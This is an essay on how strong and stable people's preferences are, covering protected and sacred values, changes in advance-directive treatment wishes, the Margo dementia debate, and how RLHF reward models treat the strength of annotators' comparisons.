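Baron and Spranca propose that protected values are rules about actions rather than judgements of outcomes, which would explain several of their odd features. People with a protected value for forests tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. They feel obliged not to destroy a forest themselves, even when someone else will if they don't. They get angry at the suggestion of a trade-off, and they tend to deny that one is necessary. In five studies, each of these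 features was associated with refusing trade-offs.

Even a few such answers can make a survey's results unusable. If 99 people would pay $20 to save a forest and one says it is worth any sum, the average is infinite. If someone else says the same about hospital beds, there is no way to divide a budget between the two.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) study "sacred values", which a community treats as having infinite or transcendent importance. An offer to exchange one of these for money is a taboo trade-off. In their account, people resist trading friendship for money because making the comparison damages the friendship, not because the two are hard to compare. Someone who works out how much money he would take for a friend is already less of a friend. They predict that people will be outraged by others who consider such trades, and more outraged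 the longer those others consider them, even if they eventually decide correctly. They also predict that people who consider such a trade themselves will feel tainted and look for ways to reaffirm their values. In two experiments, proposals to put a price on sacred values did provoke outrage and this kind of "moral cleansing".

On this account, a sacred value may stay stable because its holder won't reflect on it. The dog owner's consistent refusals would then be no evidence of what he would decide if he did think about selling.

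Whether people treat a trade-off as taboo can also depend on how it is described. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a trade-off they would otherwise call outrageous when it is presented as routine, or as tragic, meaning a choice between two sacred values. For example, a hospital director's refusal to fund a child's operation sounds outrageous if the aim is to save money, but like a painful duty if the money would pay for other children's operations.

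### Counterexamples and tiny risks

If the margin really is infinite, no benefit should be large enough to override a protected value. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) tested this by asking people to imagine such a benefit. In the first experiment, 50 students considered 13 actions, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest or electing a politician who had made racist comments. They called an action unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits" 57% of the time. When the interviewer asked them to imagine a large enough benefit, they could do so for about half of those actions, but they withdrew only about a tenth of their original refusals.

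In a later experiment, 63 people answered questions about eight protected values twice. In between, they tried to think of counterexamples to all, half or none of the items. Among those who did this for half of the items, the share of absolute refusals fell from 48% to 34% on the items they had thought about and stayed about the same on the others (46% and 47%). So answering again did not cause the drop, and people who had found an exception to one of their absolute rules did not go on to question the rest.

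People named a counterexample for about two thirds of the values they had called absolute, but still called about half of those values absolute afterward. Most of the counterexamples involved giving up some of what the value protects to save more of it, such as sacrificing some species to save more species.

The instructions may have encouraged people to drop their refusals. Participants were told that in some cases people could possibly imagine benefits great enough "if they tried to do so", which hinted at what the researchers expected. Participants also answered again within the same session, and their refusals might have returned a week later.

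Two more experiments avoided this problem by never asking anyone to reconsider. Instead, they made the harm less likely. The reasoning comes from expected utility theory. If a harm is infinitely bad, then any chance of it is infinitely bad too, because a ten-millionth of infinity is still infinity. Suppose someone accepts a 1 in 10,000,000 chance of harm H in return for a certain benefit B. Then

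B > H / 10,000,000, so H < 10,000,000 × B

The harm may be enormously worse than the benefit is good, but the ratio between them is finite.

In one of these experiments, 49 people decided whether to approve a new genetically engineered wheat that might, for example, wipe out a wild plant but cut child malnutrition in the poorest countries. They rated each combination of probabilities and then said which general statements they agreed with. The table shows how often they approved the wheat when its benefit was certain.

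| Chance of the harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People in the last column had mostly said that the wheat was acceptable only if it caused no harm, though they had often just approved it with a small chance of harm. Their protected values did matter, since they approved the wheat much less often than other people at every level of risk. But their approval still varied with the risk, like other people's, so they behaved as if their margin was large but finite.

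Participants may have rounded one in ten million down to zero. Baron and Leshner therefore also varied the amount of harm, from one instance to 125, in a final experiment with 52 people. If one dolphin's death is infinitely bad, 125 deaths can't be worse. Yet the number mattered about as much to people with protected values as to people without them. When the risk was one in ten million and only one instance of harm was at stake, people with protected values allowed it more than half the time.

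Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". The phrase is slightly unfair to the people with protected values in the wheat experiment, who still withheld approval in more than half of cases when the risk was only one in ten million. Their claim that the preference had no limit was what proved weak. Thinking of an exception may also correct an overstatement without changing the underlying preference. A woman who says she would never trade a life for money, and then remembers that she crosses busy roads to go to work, does not value life any less than before.

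Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, found that even the apparent indifference to numbers depends on how researchers ask. In one scenario, a dam threatens 20 species of fish, and opening it would save them but kill off some species downstream. Half of the 74 students read that two species would die, then gave the largest number of species they would let die and still open the dam. The other half said yes or no to opening it for each of five possible losses, which were 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 species.

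With the first method, students with protected values accepted fewer deaths than other students, as in earlier research, and so seemed less concerned with the total. With the second, they accepted more deaths than other students in order to save the 20. Bartels and Medin suggest that the first method draws attention to whether to do harm at all, while a list of possible trades implies that some trade is expected. They borrow Kahneman's analogy of a man who may refuse to sell a family heirloom at any price but, if he decides to sell, holds out for the best price because he respects it.

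### Rules that are firm but not absolute

Someone who admits an exception may still have good reason to keep the rule. Utilitarian philosophers, who judge actions by their consequences, have long argued that people should follow some rules without exception even though exceptions exist, because they can't reliably tell when they are facing one. Baron and Leshner give the example of political terrorism. Most terrorists believe their cause justifies terrorism, but in hindsight almost none were right, so it is better never to commit it, even when it seems worthwhile.

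This reply changes what a refusal means. When the dog owner says "I would never sell him," he might be reporting an infinite margin, which a single counterexample would refute, and he would presumably sell the dog to pay for his daughter's surgery. Or he might be stating a policy of not entertaining offers, which he adopted because he knows he can talk himself into things. He could then make an exception for the surgery without contradicting himself, and keep turning down $200 or $20,000 without weighing the offer.

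Baron and Leshner asked people about 15 actions and offered them a choice of explanations. In only 9% of cases did people choose the philosophers' version, that worthwhile exceptions exist but nobody can recognise them, so it is best never to act on them. In 28%, they said the action was unacceptable as a general rule but that "we should make exceptions to it if we are sure enough". In 38%, they still could not imagine any situation in which the action would be acceptable.

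People also found ways to live with conflicts between their protected values. In another of the experiments, 52 people imagined that they were president and had to cut one of two government programmes, such as famine relief or the enforcement of laws against racial discrimination. When they had called both programmes untouchable, they mostly resolved the conflict as they did any other, by choosing one or cutting some of each. In two thirds of these cases, they did not think it immoral to sacrifice either one. But they were about twice as likely as with ordinary programmes (23% of cases compared with 12%) to say that such choices can always be avoided, a belief that lets a person keep two absolute rules until she has to break one.

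## Treatment wishes written down before illness

An advance directive states which treatments, such as resuscitation, a ventilator or tube feeding, a person would want or refuse if she became unable to decide for herself. Doctors turn to it when they can no longer ask her, perhaps ten years after she signed it, and treat her old preference as binding on the assumption that it would have lasted. Someone with a protected value can reconsider it when she first has to give something up for it, but a person who signs a directive may not get that chance.

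### How many people keep the same wishes

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found that more than 70% of wishes stayed the same in 17 of the 24 studies with enough data to calculate the figure. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 later studies and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In ten of these, at least half of the patients changed their wishes.

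Some of the disagreement comes from how the reviewers counted. Murali and colleagues classed a patient as unstable if she changed her answer even once, so the more often researchers ask, the more likely she is to be classed as unstable. Suppose a patient's logit margin stays at 2. Through noise alone, she has a 21% chance of giving at least one different answer in two interviews, 40% in four and 59% in seven, an increase of between seven and eight percentage points per extra interview. In the 15 better studies, the share of unstable patients was about seven points higher for each additional interview. The close match is partly luck, because the studies differed in many other ways, but it shows that frequent changes of answer need not mean that patients' values are changing.

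The individual studies also suggest a good deal of noise. Researchers visited 265 Dutch outpatients with advanced lung, heart or kidney disease four times in a year. About two thirds of those who finished the study changed their willingness to accept life-sustaining treatment at least once, but the overall share who were willing stayed the same. According to *Predicting Changes in Preferences for Life-Sustaining Treatment* (2012), which drew on the same trial, just over a third of patients changed their minds about resuscitation or ventilation. Patients who were steady on one of these measures were no more likely than other patients to be steady on the second.

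In an American study, researchers asked 189 older people with advanced illness whether they would risk a mental or physical disability to avoid death. They repeated the question at least every four months for up to two years. Nearly half of the participants became more willing and then less, or the reverse. These reversals were common even among people whose health was stable.

Mood is one likely cause of changes in treatment wishes. In *Current negative mood encourages changes in end-of-life treatment decisions*, Sharman (2011) put people in a good or bad mood before they chose treatments for imaginary illnesses, then repeated the procedure four weeks later. Those in a bad mood the second time changed more of their decisions. A hospital stay can also change wishes temporarily. In a study of 401 people over 65, 88 answered extra questions roughly two weeks after leaving hospital. They wanted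 less life-sustaining treatment than before, but several months later they wanted nearly as much as they had originally. A directive signed during those first weeks at home might have recorded a refusal that the person dropped within months.

People are also poor judges of whether their own wishes have changed. Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018), in *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, followed more than 5,000 Dutch holders of advance directives for six years. Every 18 months, they asked those who had been through an event such as an illness or a bereavement whether their wishes had changed, and fewer than 2% said yes. Yet in the same periods, between 6% and 10% of the members of a right-to-die association altered their directive or wrote a new one, though some may only have been adding a document. Peter Ditto and Elizabeth Loftus instead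 compared older people's answers a year apart. About a third had changed their minds, and most of those did not realise it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study questions accuracy of our memory, living wills*. The relatives who might have to speak for them did worse, misremembering in 86% of cases, according to Scoop, a New Zealand news site.

### Refusals and requests

Auriemma and colleagues found that refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it. In the best-known example, Wittink and colleagues (2008) surveyed 818 physicians, who presumably knew what the treatments involved, in 1999 and again three years later. The physicians were Johns Hopkins University graduates with an average age of 69, and 92% were white men, according to NEJM Clinician. They imagined having brain damage that left them unable to recognise people or speak understandably, but no terminal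 illness. Wittink and colleagues concluded that it was most important to recheck the preferences of people who wanted aggressive treatment or had no directive.

In *Advance Directives, Medical Conditions, and Preferences for End-of-Life Care Among Physicians*, Gallo, Abshire and colleagues (2019) extended the study to 12 years and 898 physicians. They sorted the physicians into three groups: those who declined most treatments (61%), those who wanted most of them (14%), and those who would accept little more than antibiotics and intravenous fluids (25%).

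A minority view can look unstable even when its holders are as firm as everyone else. This can happen if 80% of people truly want to refuse a treatment, 20% truly want it, and everyone gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

| First answer | Share of people | Share of them who truly hold that view | Same answer next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 74% | 97% | 88% |
| Want | 26% | 69% | 65% |

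Nearly a third of those who ask for the treatment do so by mistake, because most people refuse it and their mistakes add substantially to the small group who ask. If requests and refusals were equally common, the difference in their stability would disappear. Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues (2019), in *The stability of treatment preferences among patients with advanced cancer*, asked 104 patients each month whether they would rather extend life, even with more pain, or relieve pain, even if it shortened life. The patients split almost evenly, 53% to 47%. A month later, 83% of those who had chosen longer life gave the same answer, as did 78% of those who had chosen comfort, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over up to three months, 68% of patients never changed their answer. Refusals may therefore be more stable elsewhere partly because they are more common.

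### Planning, firmness and extremity

Writing a directive might make a preference more stable, or people with stable preferences might be more likely to write one. In the 2014 review, patients who had planned ahead changed less. Murali and colleagues found no clear evidence that planning protected against change. In one of their studies, patients with an earlier plan were more likely to change where they wanted to die. In three randomised trials, planning between interviews made no significant difference to how many people changed. Gallo and colleagues found that doctors without a directive were less likely to leave the group that wanted most treatments. Planning may therefore be associated more with a move towards refusing treatment than with stability in general.

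The researchers seldom asked how firmly people held their wishes. The closest evidence is about where people want to die. In one study that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients with no clear preference at the start were the most likely to change, and patients who wanted to die at home were the least likely. Many treatment wishes may not be firm to begin with, since in other experiments people filling in a directive were more likely to refuse life-sustaining treatment when refusal was the default than when they had to choose it.

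Evidence on extremity is no better. AHRQ's *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, a summary from a United States health research agency, describes 50 older people who rated seven conditions twice, 5 to 16 months apart. For coma, uncontrollable pain, and the inability to reason or communicate, between a quarter and a third of those who had rated the condition worse than death later rated it better than death. Answers changed more when the gap was longer, which suggests drift. But a rating of "worse than death" doesn't measure how extreme a preference is, because someone who considers coma slightly worse than death gives the same answer as someone who considers it far worse.

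*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* used importance ratings instead. Frail older people tended to rate extending life near one end of the scale or the other, yet only 61% gave stable ratings over 24 weeks, compared with 80% or more for goals such as comfort and independence. These percentages are hard to compare fairly because most people rated the other goals as important, and answers agree more often by chance when nearly everyone gives the same one.

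None of these researchers measured the margin by which patients preferred one choice over the other. They could estimate it by asking each patient about the same treatment at several different odds of recovery. A patient who would refuse a ventilator even with a 90% chance of full recovery prefers refusal more strongly than one who would refuse it only when the chance falls below 10%. The researchers could then test whether the margin predicts patients' new answers a year later.

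Patients' beliefs about their illness may matter more than any of these factors. Jabbarian and colleagues' patients were all expected to live six months or less, but half did not describe themselves as terminally ill. Of that half, 29% changed their preference within a month, compared with 13% of the others. The result is borderline, but Murali and colleagues also found several studies in which patients who misunderstood their prognosis changed more. Some of these patients may have held a strong preference that depended on one mistaken belief, like the patient who thought a drug would cure her.

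### Learning to live with what one dreaded

People can also be wrong about how an illness will feel. Healthy people often expect life with a serious disability to be much worse than the people living it report. Riis and colleagues (2005) asked dialysis patients and matched healthy people to record their mood at random moments for a week. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy group's, though healthy people had predicted otherwise.

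This is adaptation, and it has several causes. Someone imagining paralysis thinks of the walks she would lose and forgets the meals, friends and television that would still fill most of her day. Once paralysed, she learns new skills, finds other pleasures and compares herself with different people. She may also come to use the rating scale differently, so a 7 after the injury may not mean what it did before. But people adapt to unrelenting pain far less easily than to some other conditions, and even a patient who is usually cheerful may give up a great deal to be healthy again.

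Adaptation mostly pushes people towards finding the condition bearable, so it is directed revision rather than drift. The push can also be largest where the refusal is strongest. Suppose ordinary life is worth 10 units more than death to two people. A woman expects paralysis to cost her 14 units and a man expects it to cost him 11, so she prefers death by 4 units and he prefers it by 1. If the true cost is half what each expects, she will find life with paralysis better than death by 3 units and he will find it better by 4.5. The push was 7 units for her and 5.5 for him. In the formula for later choices, b has grown with m, and her preference reversed despite her larger margin. If the true cost had been 80% of what they expected, only her refusal would have lasted.

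The surveys of treatment wishes show little sign of such a one-way push. Nine studies in the 2014 review looked at changes in health, and Auriemma and colleagues found no consistent link between those changes and changes in preferences. But most respondents had not experienced the conditions they were judging. Researchers can ask a man who has lost the use of his legs whether he still wants to refuse treatment, but they can't ask a man in a coma, and a man with advanced dementia may not understand the question. Advance directives take effect in just those conditions, so studies of people who can still answer don't test the most important cases.

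### Margo and her earlier self

Philosophers have argued about the dementia case for decades, often using a real patient as the example. Andrew Firlik, a medical student, described a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She enjoyed her books, though she no longer read them in order, and painted the same simple picture again and again. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had years earlier signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. If she then caught pneumonia, the document would rule out the antibiotics that would cure it.

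Dworkin argued that respecting Margo's autonomy means following the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as the pleasure of painting, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. A woman who has valued her independence may believe that years of dependence would make her life as a whole worse, even if she enjoyed them. Dworkin saw autonomy as the ability to shape one's life by such convictions. Margo has lost that ability, so her contentment can't count as a change of mind, and her last competent decision keeps its authority. Dworkin called this precedent autonomy. He accepted that doctors might have other good reasons to treat her, but held that doing so would violate her autonomy.

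Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in 1995 that many people have no settled plan for how their lives should go, and may know little about dementia when they sign a form. Someone who refuses treatment because she wrongly expects to be miserable will no longer be able to correct the mistake. Dresser also argued that Margo would lose something by dying now, and that the state has good reason to protect a patient who enjoys her life. If personal identity depends on memory and character, the woman who signed the form and the patient may not be the same person.

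In 1999, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questioned a different step. She accepted much of Dworkin's framework but denied that people with Alzheimer's have only experiential interests. In her account, valuing something takes more than wanting it. A person who values helping others, for example, thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about them. A person can think this without remembering their whole life or being able to plan a day. Many patients in the earlier and middle stages still value things in this sense, and carers can do the planning for them. Jaworska argues that these patients' present values then have authority over the earlier document. Her argument gives much less reason to reject Dworkin's conclusion for a patient who has lost the capacity to value.

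How much adaptation matters depends on why Margo refused treatment. If she refused because she expected to suffer, her happiness shows that she was mistaken, and Dresser's objection is strong. If she refused because she did not want her life to end that way, however she felt, her happiness does not show that she was mistaken, and ignoring the document would deny her the one protection she sought against her later self. The margin might have been equally large in both cases, and a form that records only the treatment and the refusal doesn't show which reason she had.

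### What makes a refusal binding in law

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, lets people bind their doctors in advance under certain conditions. A person must be at least 18 and have capacity when she makes the decision, which means she can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate her choice. The advance decision takes effect only if she later lacks capacity, so her doctors must ask her as long as she can decide. A value learner that stored people's firmest wishes would need similar conditions.

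Only refusals of treatment are legally binding. If a patient writes that she wants a treatment, doctors must consider her wish when they judge her best interests, but they don't have to provide it. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment is binding only if she puts it in writing, signs it in front of a witness and states that it applies even if her life is at risk.

Withdrawing it is much easier. While she has capacity, she can do so at any time, without writing anything down. The refusal also becomes invalid if she later gives someone else legal authority over the same treatment, or does anything "clearly inconsistent" with its remaining her fixed decision. The Act requires capacity for a withdrawal but doesn't repeat this requirement for inconsistent behaviour, so it is arguable whether Margo's evident enjoyment of life could undo her refusal.

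A valid refusal must also apply to the situation at hand. It does not apply if the treatment or circumstances differ from those she specified, or if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something she did not anticipate would have changed her mind. A new cure could provide such grounds. Unexpected contentment might too, though a woman who wrote "even if I seem happy" has anticipated it. If there is doubt, doctors may keep her alive while they ask a court to decide, because death is irreversible and unwanted treatment can often be stopped later.

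The Act sets no expiry date for a refusal, although its code of practice advises people to review their decisions regularly. Maryanne Garry, who studied false memories of treatment wishes with Ditto and Loftus, recommended with her colleagues that living wills expire, to prompt a review. No one knows how often people should review them. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, found 40 relevant studies, most of which counted changes in treatment wishes but explained little about the reasons for them. An expiry date could also leave some people without protection. A woman who signs at 70 and develops dementia at 74 can't renew a document that lapses when she is 75, so she would lose its protection during the illness she wrote it for.

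## How reward models use the strength of a comparison

The comparisons that developers use to train AI assistants usually record which answer a person chose but not how strongly they preferred it. Annotators, often paid online workers, read a user's request and two answers from an AI system, then mark the better one. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then train the assistant to write answers that score highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

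The standard reward model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, is a Bradley-Terry model. The gap between the two answers' scores, g = r(A) − r(B), plays the part of the margin. If an annotator prefers A, the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is

loss = −ln( 1 / (1 + e^(−g)) )

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when A is ahead by 2, and 2.13 when A is behind by 2, so training raises A's score relative to B's. How strongly it does so depends on the probability the model gave to the wrong answer. That probability is 50% at a gap of zero but only 2% at a gap of 4, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide gap has little further influence.

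Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that large data sets typically include each comparison only once. One label can't show how strong a preference is, so the reward model has to infer large gaps from patterns across many pairs. If annotators nearly always prefer code that runs to code that doesn't, the model will learn to score the two far apart.

### What a 90% majority can mean

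Suppose 90% of labels favour A. The best-fitting reward gap is the log-odds, ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2, but at least three different groups of annotators could have produced those labels.

| Annotators | Labels for A | Different answers when asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards A and picks it 90% of the time | 90% | 18% |
| 90% always pick A and 10% always pick B | 90% | 0% |
| Everyone firmly prefers A but labels one pair in five by coin flip | 90% | 18% |

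The value 2.2 describes individual preference margins only in the first group. In the second, everyone's margin could be huge, and an assistant that always gave answer A would disappoint a tenth of its users every time. The third group follows a model from *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which annotators judge some pairs carefully and guess on the others.

Asking everyone twice would identify the second group, but it wouldn't distinguish the first from the third. To tell those two apart, a researcher could check whether contradictions become rarer as the pairs become more lopsided. This should happen if people waver on close calls, but not if they guess on a fixed share of all pairs.

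*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) represents an annotator's ability as a number that multiplies the true score difference, ranging from zero for random labels to infinity for perfect ones. The same labels could therefore come from experts judging a small difference or novices judging a large one, because choices depend only on the ratio of that difference to the noise.

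In practice, the gap may not even measure how far annotators agree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two data sets in which several people had labelled each pair. Annotators had more than slight preferences for different answers on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Little of this disagreement came from carelessness. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one.

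Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley-Terry reward models on these data and tested whether small gaps identified the pairs that sharply divided people. When they compared one such pair from MultiPref with one other pair, the divisive pair had the smaller gap only 44% to 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Training on every individual label instead of the majority vote did not help. A developer who read a large gap as a strong preference, or even as broad agreement, would often be wrong.

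### Asking annotators how much better

The obvious remedy is to ask. For Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, annotators marked the preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. According to Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Meta tried subtracting a fixed number c from the score gap in the loss:

loss = −ln( 1 / (1 + e^(−(g − c))) )

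One version set c to 3 for pairs marked "significantly better" and to 2, 1 and 0 for the three weaker labels. With c at 3, a score gap of 2 has a loss of 1.31, compared with 0.13 if c were 0, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Machine-learning researchers call c a margin. Developers choose it as a target for the gap rather than estimating from the data how much more people value the better answer.

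Afsharrad and colleagues replace the fixed numbers with thresholds that the model learns along with the scores. An annotator can be pictured as feeling a difference equal to the score gap plus some noise, and the thresholds divide the possible differences into labels. With thresholds at ±0.5 and ±2 and a score gap of 1, the model predicts "much better" 27% of the time, "slightly better" 35%, "equal or unsure" 20%, and one of the two labels in favour of the other answer 18%. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds to make the annotators' actual labels as probable as possible.

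Afsharrad and colleagues tested their method in 12 comparisons, using three base models, two training sets and two benchmarks. The best version beat the Llama 2 loss in nine and tied in one, but it beat all three older methods in only seven. It was clearly better at predicting how strong a preference annotators would report. On 448 new pairs, it came within one step of the right label on a seven-step scale 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the best older method.

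It also made 35% fewer errors on one benchmark than a plain Bradley-Terry model, and when it was wrong, the average gap was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for the plain model. The smaller gap may partly reflect a change of scale, because the method penalises large thresholds, which tends to keep all its gaps small, even when it is correct.

Learning a threshold still means assuming that annotators use the labels in the same way. One person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". Similarly, people in the lottery experiments used the slider to express certainty as well as strength. Kaufmann and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each annotator's labels only with that person's other labels. Their method sorts a person's comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the model to reproduce that order. A pair marked as clear should then get a wider reward gap than one marked as slight,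 but the method doesn't specify how much wider.

On MultiPref, this raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by only 0.6 percentage points over plain Bradley-Terry, which could easily be due to chance. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute the small gain to noisy self-reports and a shortage of rankings that contain both labels. When they ranked pairs by how far four annotators agreed, accuracy rose by 3 points, and the model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match plain Bradley-Terry. Agreement was the most successful signal in that experiment, but it does not show how much any one person cares, and a score gap already reflects both without separating them.

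### Timing the choice and modelling the split

Response times could distinguish between strong preferences better than choices, which are least informative when preferences are strong. In the drift-diffusion model that *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses, someone with a margin of 10 decides about 40% faster on average than someone with a margin of 6, a difference that a few dozen decisions could reveal. The paper also proves that a reward model can't always adapt to a new kind of person from their choices alone, and that response times remove this obstacle.

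In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) show that when simple reward functions are estimated from choices alone, the error can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards. Adding response times reduces this to polynomial growth, so estimation needs far fewer comparisons when preferences are strong. Their experiments on preferences between images supported the theory.

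Comparing two long answers takes much longer than comparing two pictures, and most of that time goes to reading, so it is a poor measure of how close the choice was. Kaufmann and colleagues found no benefit from using response times from MultiPref, but annotators there also had to rate the answers on several qualities and justify their choice, which lengthened the recorded times. Simpler tasks might give a cleaner signal, but the benefit of using response times for text is still mostly theoretical.

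Zhang and colleagues model disagreement instead. Their reward model gives each answer an average score and a spread, and it calculates the spread of the difference with the same square root that Thurstone used in 1927. People should agree on a pair with a large average gap and a small spread, and split over a pair with a wide spread. This model picked out the divisive MultiPref pairs 62% of the time, up from 46%, and predicted individual labels just as accurately as before (66%). That is only modestly better than guessing, but useful to developers who want to know where a single answer won't suit everyone. Since each person labelled a pair once, the spread doesn't show whether people disagree with each other or waver in their own judgments.

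### Whether annotators repeat their labels

None of these methods shows that a "much better" label will last. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests this most directly. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, and only one answer in each pair used personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices.

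| First label | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |

The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance. About 150 repeated pairs of each kind would probably be enough to detect a difference this large, though more would be needed if some of the ten people were much steadier than others. The researchers also selected pairs in which the answers differed substantially, so people might be less consistent on ordinary pairs.

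If participants had been forced to choose one option each time, these rates would correspond to logit margins of roughly 1.7 and 0.9. They could also answer "about the same", so these margins are only a rough guide. On these figures, "much better" describes a moderate preference, far from one that a value learner could safely treat as fixed. The study also cannot separate noise from drift, because nobody judged the same pair twice in one session.

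Other evidence comes from ratings of single answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two data sets for cases where a person had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One annotator gave the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the AI offers to help, scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. When annotators rated the harmfulness of requests with the same meaning but different wording, 17% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

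These examples show that labels can be very unstable, but not how often they are. Ghafouri and colleagues chose their 44 identical cases because the scores differed, so the cases can't show how often scores change. Raters also had little reason to prefer one score to another for the greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues report that in more widely used RLHF data sets, the same person rarely judges the same output twice, so those data sets don't allow the rate to be calculated either.

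Studies of related tasks give mixed results. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in texts before and after a long annotation project. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they agreed with their own earlier labels at 0.44, with experts higher at 0.51, and with each other at about 0.32. Some of the changes may have been improvements, since annotators who had learned something would revise a few labels. By contrast, when annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two AI answers were, no repeated rating changed by more than one point out of five. People may judge similarity more consistently than quality, though a one-point change could still reverse a preference.

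Annotators may also fail to recognise their own choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the choice blindness experiment with 50 online workers, who picked the better of two AI answers and then explained why. On four of their 20 trials, the page secretly showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The workers did not object to 91% of these swaps. Wu did not report whether workers with strong preferences noticed more often, so the experiment does not show whether a wide margin protects against this error.

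### When the model chooses the questions

Labels cost money, so developers often want to ask only the most useful questions. In active learning, an algorithm uses the answers so far to select each new comparison, often the one whose outcome the model is least able to predict. But a model may predict 50% either because it has too little data about the person or because it has correctly learned that she finds the options about equally good.

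Suppose a reward model treats two hypotheses as equally likely: a woman prefers giving a kidney to patient A by 3 units, or to patient B by 3 units. If she picks A, the first hypothesis becomes about 95% likely. If her margin is zero, she is equally likely to pick either patient, and a different answer next week would probably look like a change of mind. Irrelevant influences, such as a decoy option, also distort close calls the most.

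Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, identify three assumptions behind such methods: that preferences are stable and don't depend on the order of questions, that the model can represent how the person decides, and that answers contain little noise. They tested what happens when each assumption fails by simulating people who answered up to 50 questions. One active method picked the pair closest to the model's decision boundary. Another, a Bayesian method, picked the pair whose answer was expected to give the model the most information. They compared both methods with choosing questions at random.

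Noise on close calls did limited harm to the Bayesian method, which kept its advantage over random questions even when answers were very noisy. The simpler method lost its advantage. A likely reason is that the Bayesian method can distinguish between the two kinds of 50% prediction. It favors pairs for which plausible accounts of the person's preferences give confident but opposite predictions over pairs for which they all predict a tie.

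Changes in the preferences themselves were more damaging. When the simulated people used ten features and switched to new priorities after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen their earlier questions to learn about the old priorities. With five features and an early change, the Bayesian method usually recovered. When people's weights fluctuated from one question to the next, active learning rarely helped. It also helped little when people followed simple rules that the model could not represent, such as a cut-off at age 50.

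Keswani and colleagues used simulated people, so their results can't show how often real people behave this way. The kidney experiments suggest that some do, at least between sessions.

Mistakes on close pairs may also do the most harm to the reward model. Wu took a standard set of about 160,000 comparisons and reversed 30% of the labels before training. When the reversed labels were on the closest pairs, a small reward model ranked 40% of test pairs differently. When they were on the most lopsided pairs, it ranked 23% differently. Reversing half of all labels at random, which leaves no information in them, changed the ranking of 44%. Wu concludes that much of what a reward model learns comes from close pairs. If so, an active learner that collects mostly close pairs is relying on the labels that people are least likely to repeat.

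### Repeated questions and an "undecided" answer

Some remedies are easy to apply. If a person's early answers are unsettled, Keswani and colleagues suggest discarding them or giving more weight to recent ones. They also suggest using a model that can represent rules and interactions between features, though this makes it harder to find good questions. A developer could also include some randomly chosen questions to check whether the active learner is doing worse than random selection.

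Repeating questions is the most direct way to measure stability. Liu and colleagues propose it as a check on annotators, because an expert who disagrees with an annotator may simply have different tastes. In their model, the chance that two labels from the same person match is

P(match) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here η is the share of pairs the annotator judges carefully, and δ/2 is the chance that a careful first judgement differs from the second. If δ is 0.1, an annotator who is always careful will give the same judgement both times for 95% of pairs, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs will do so for 86%.

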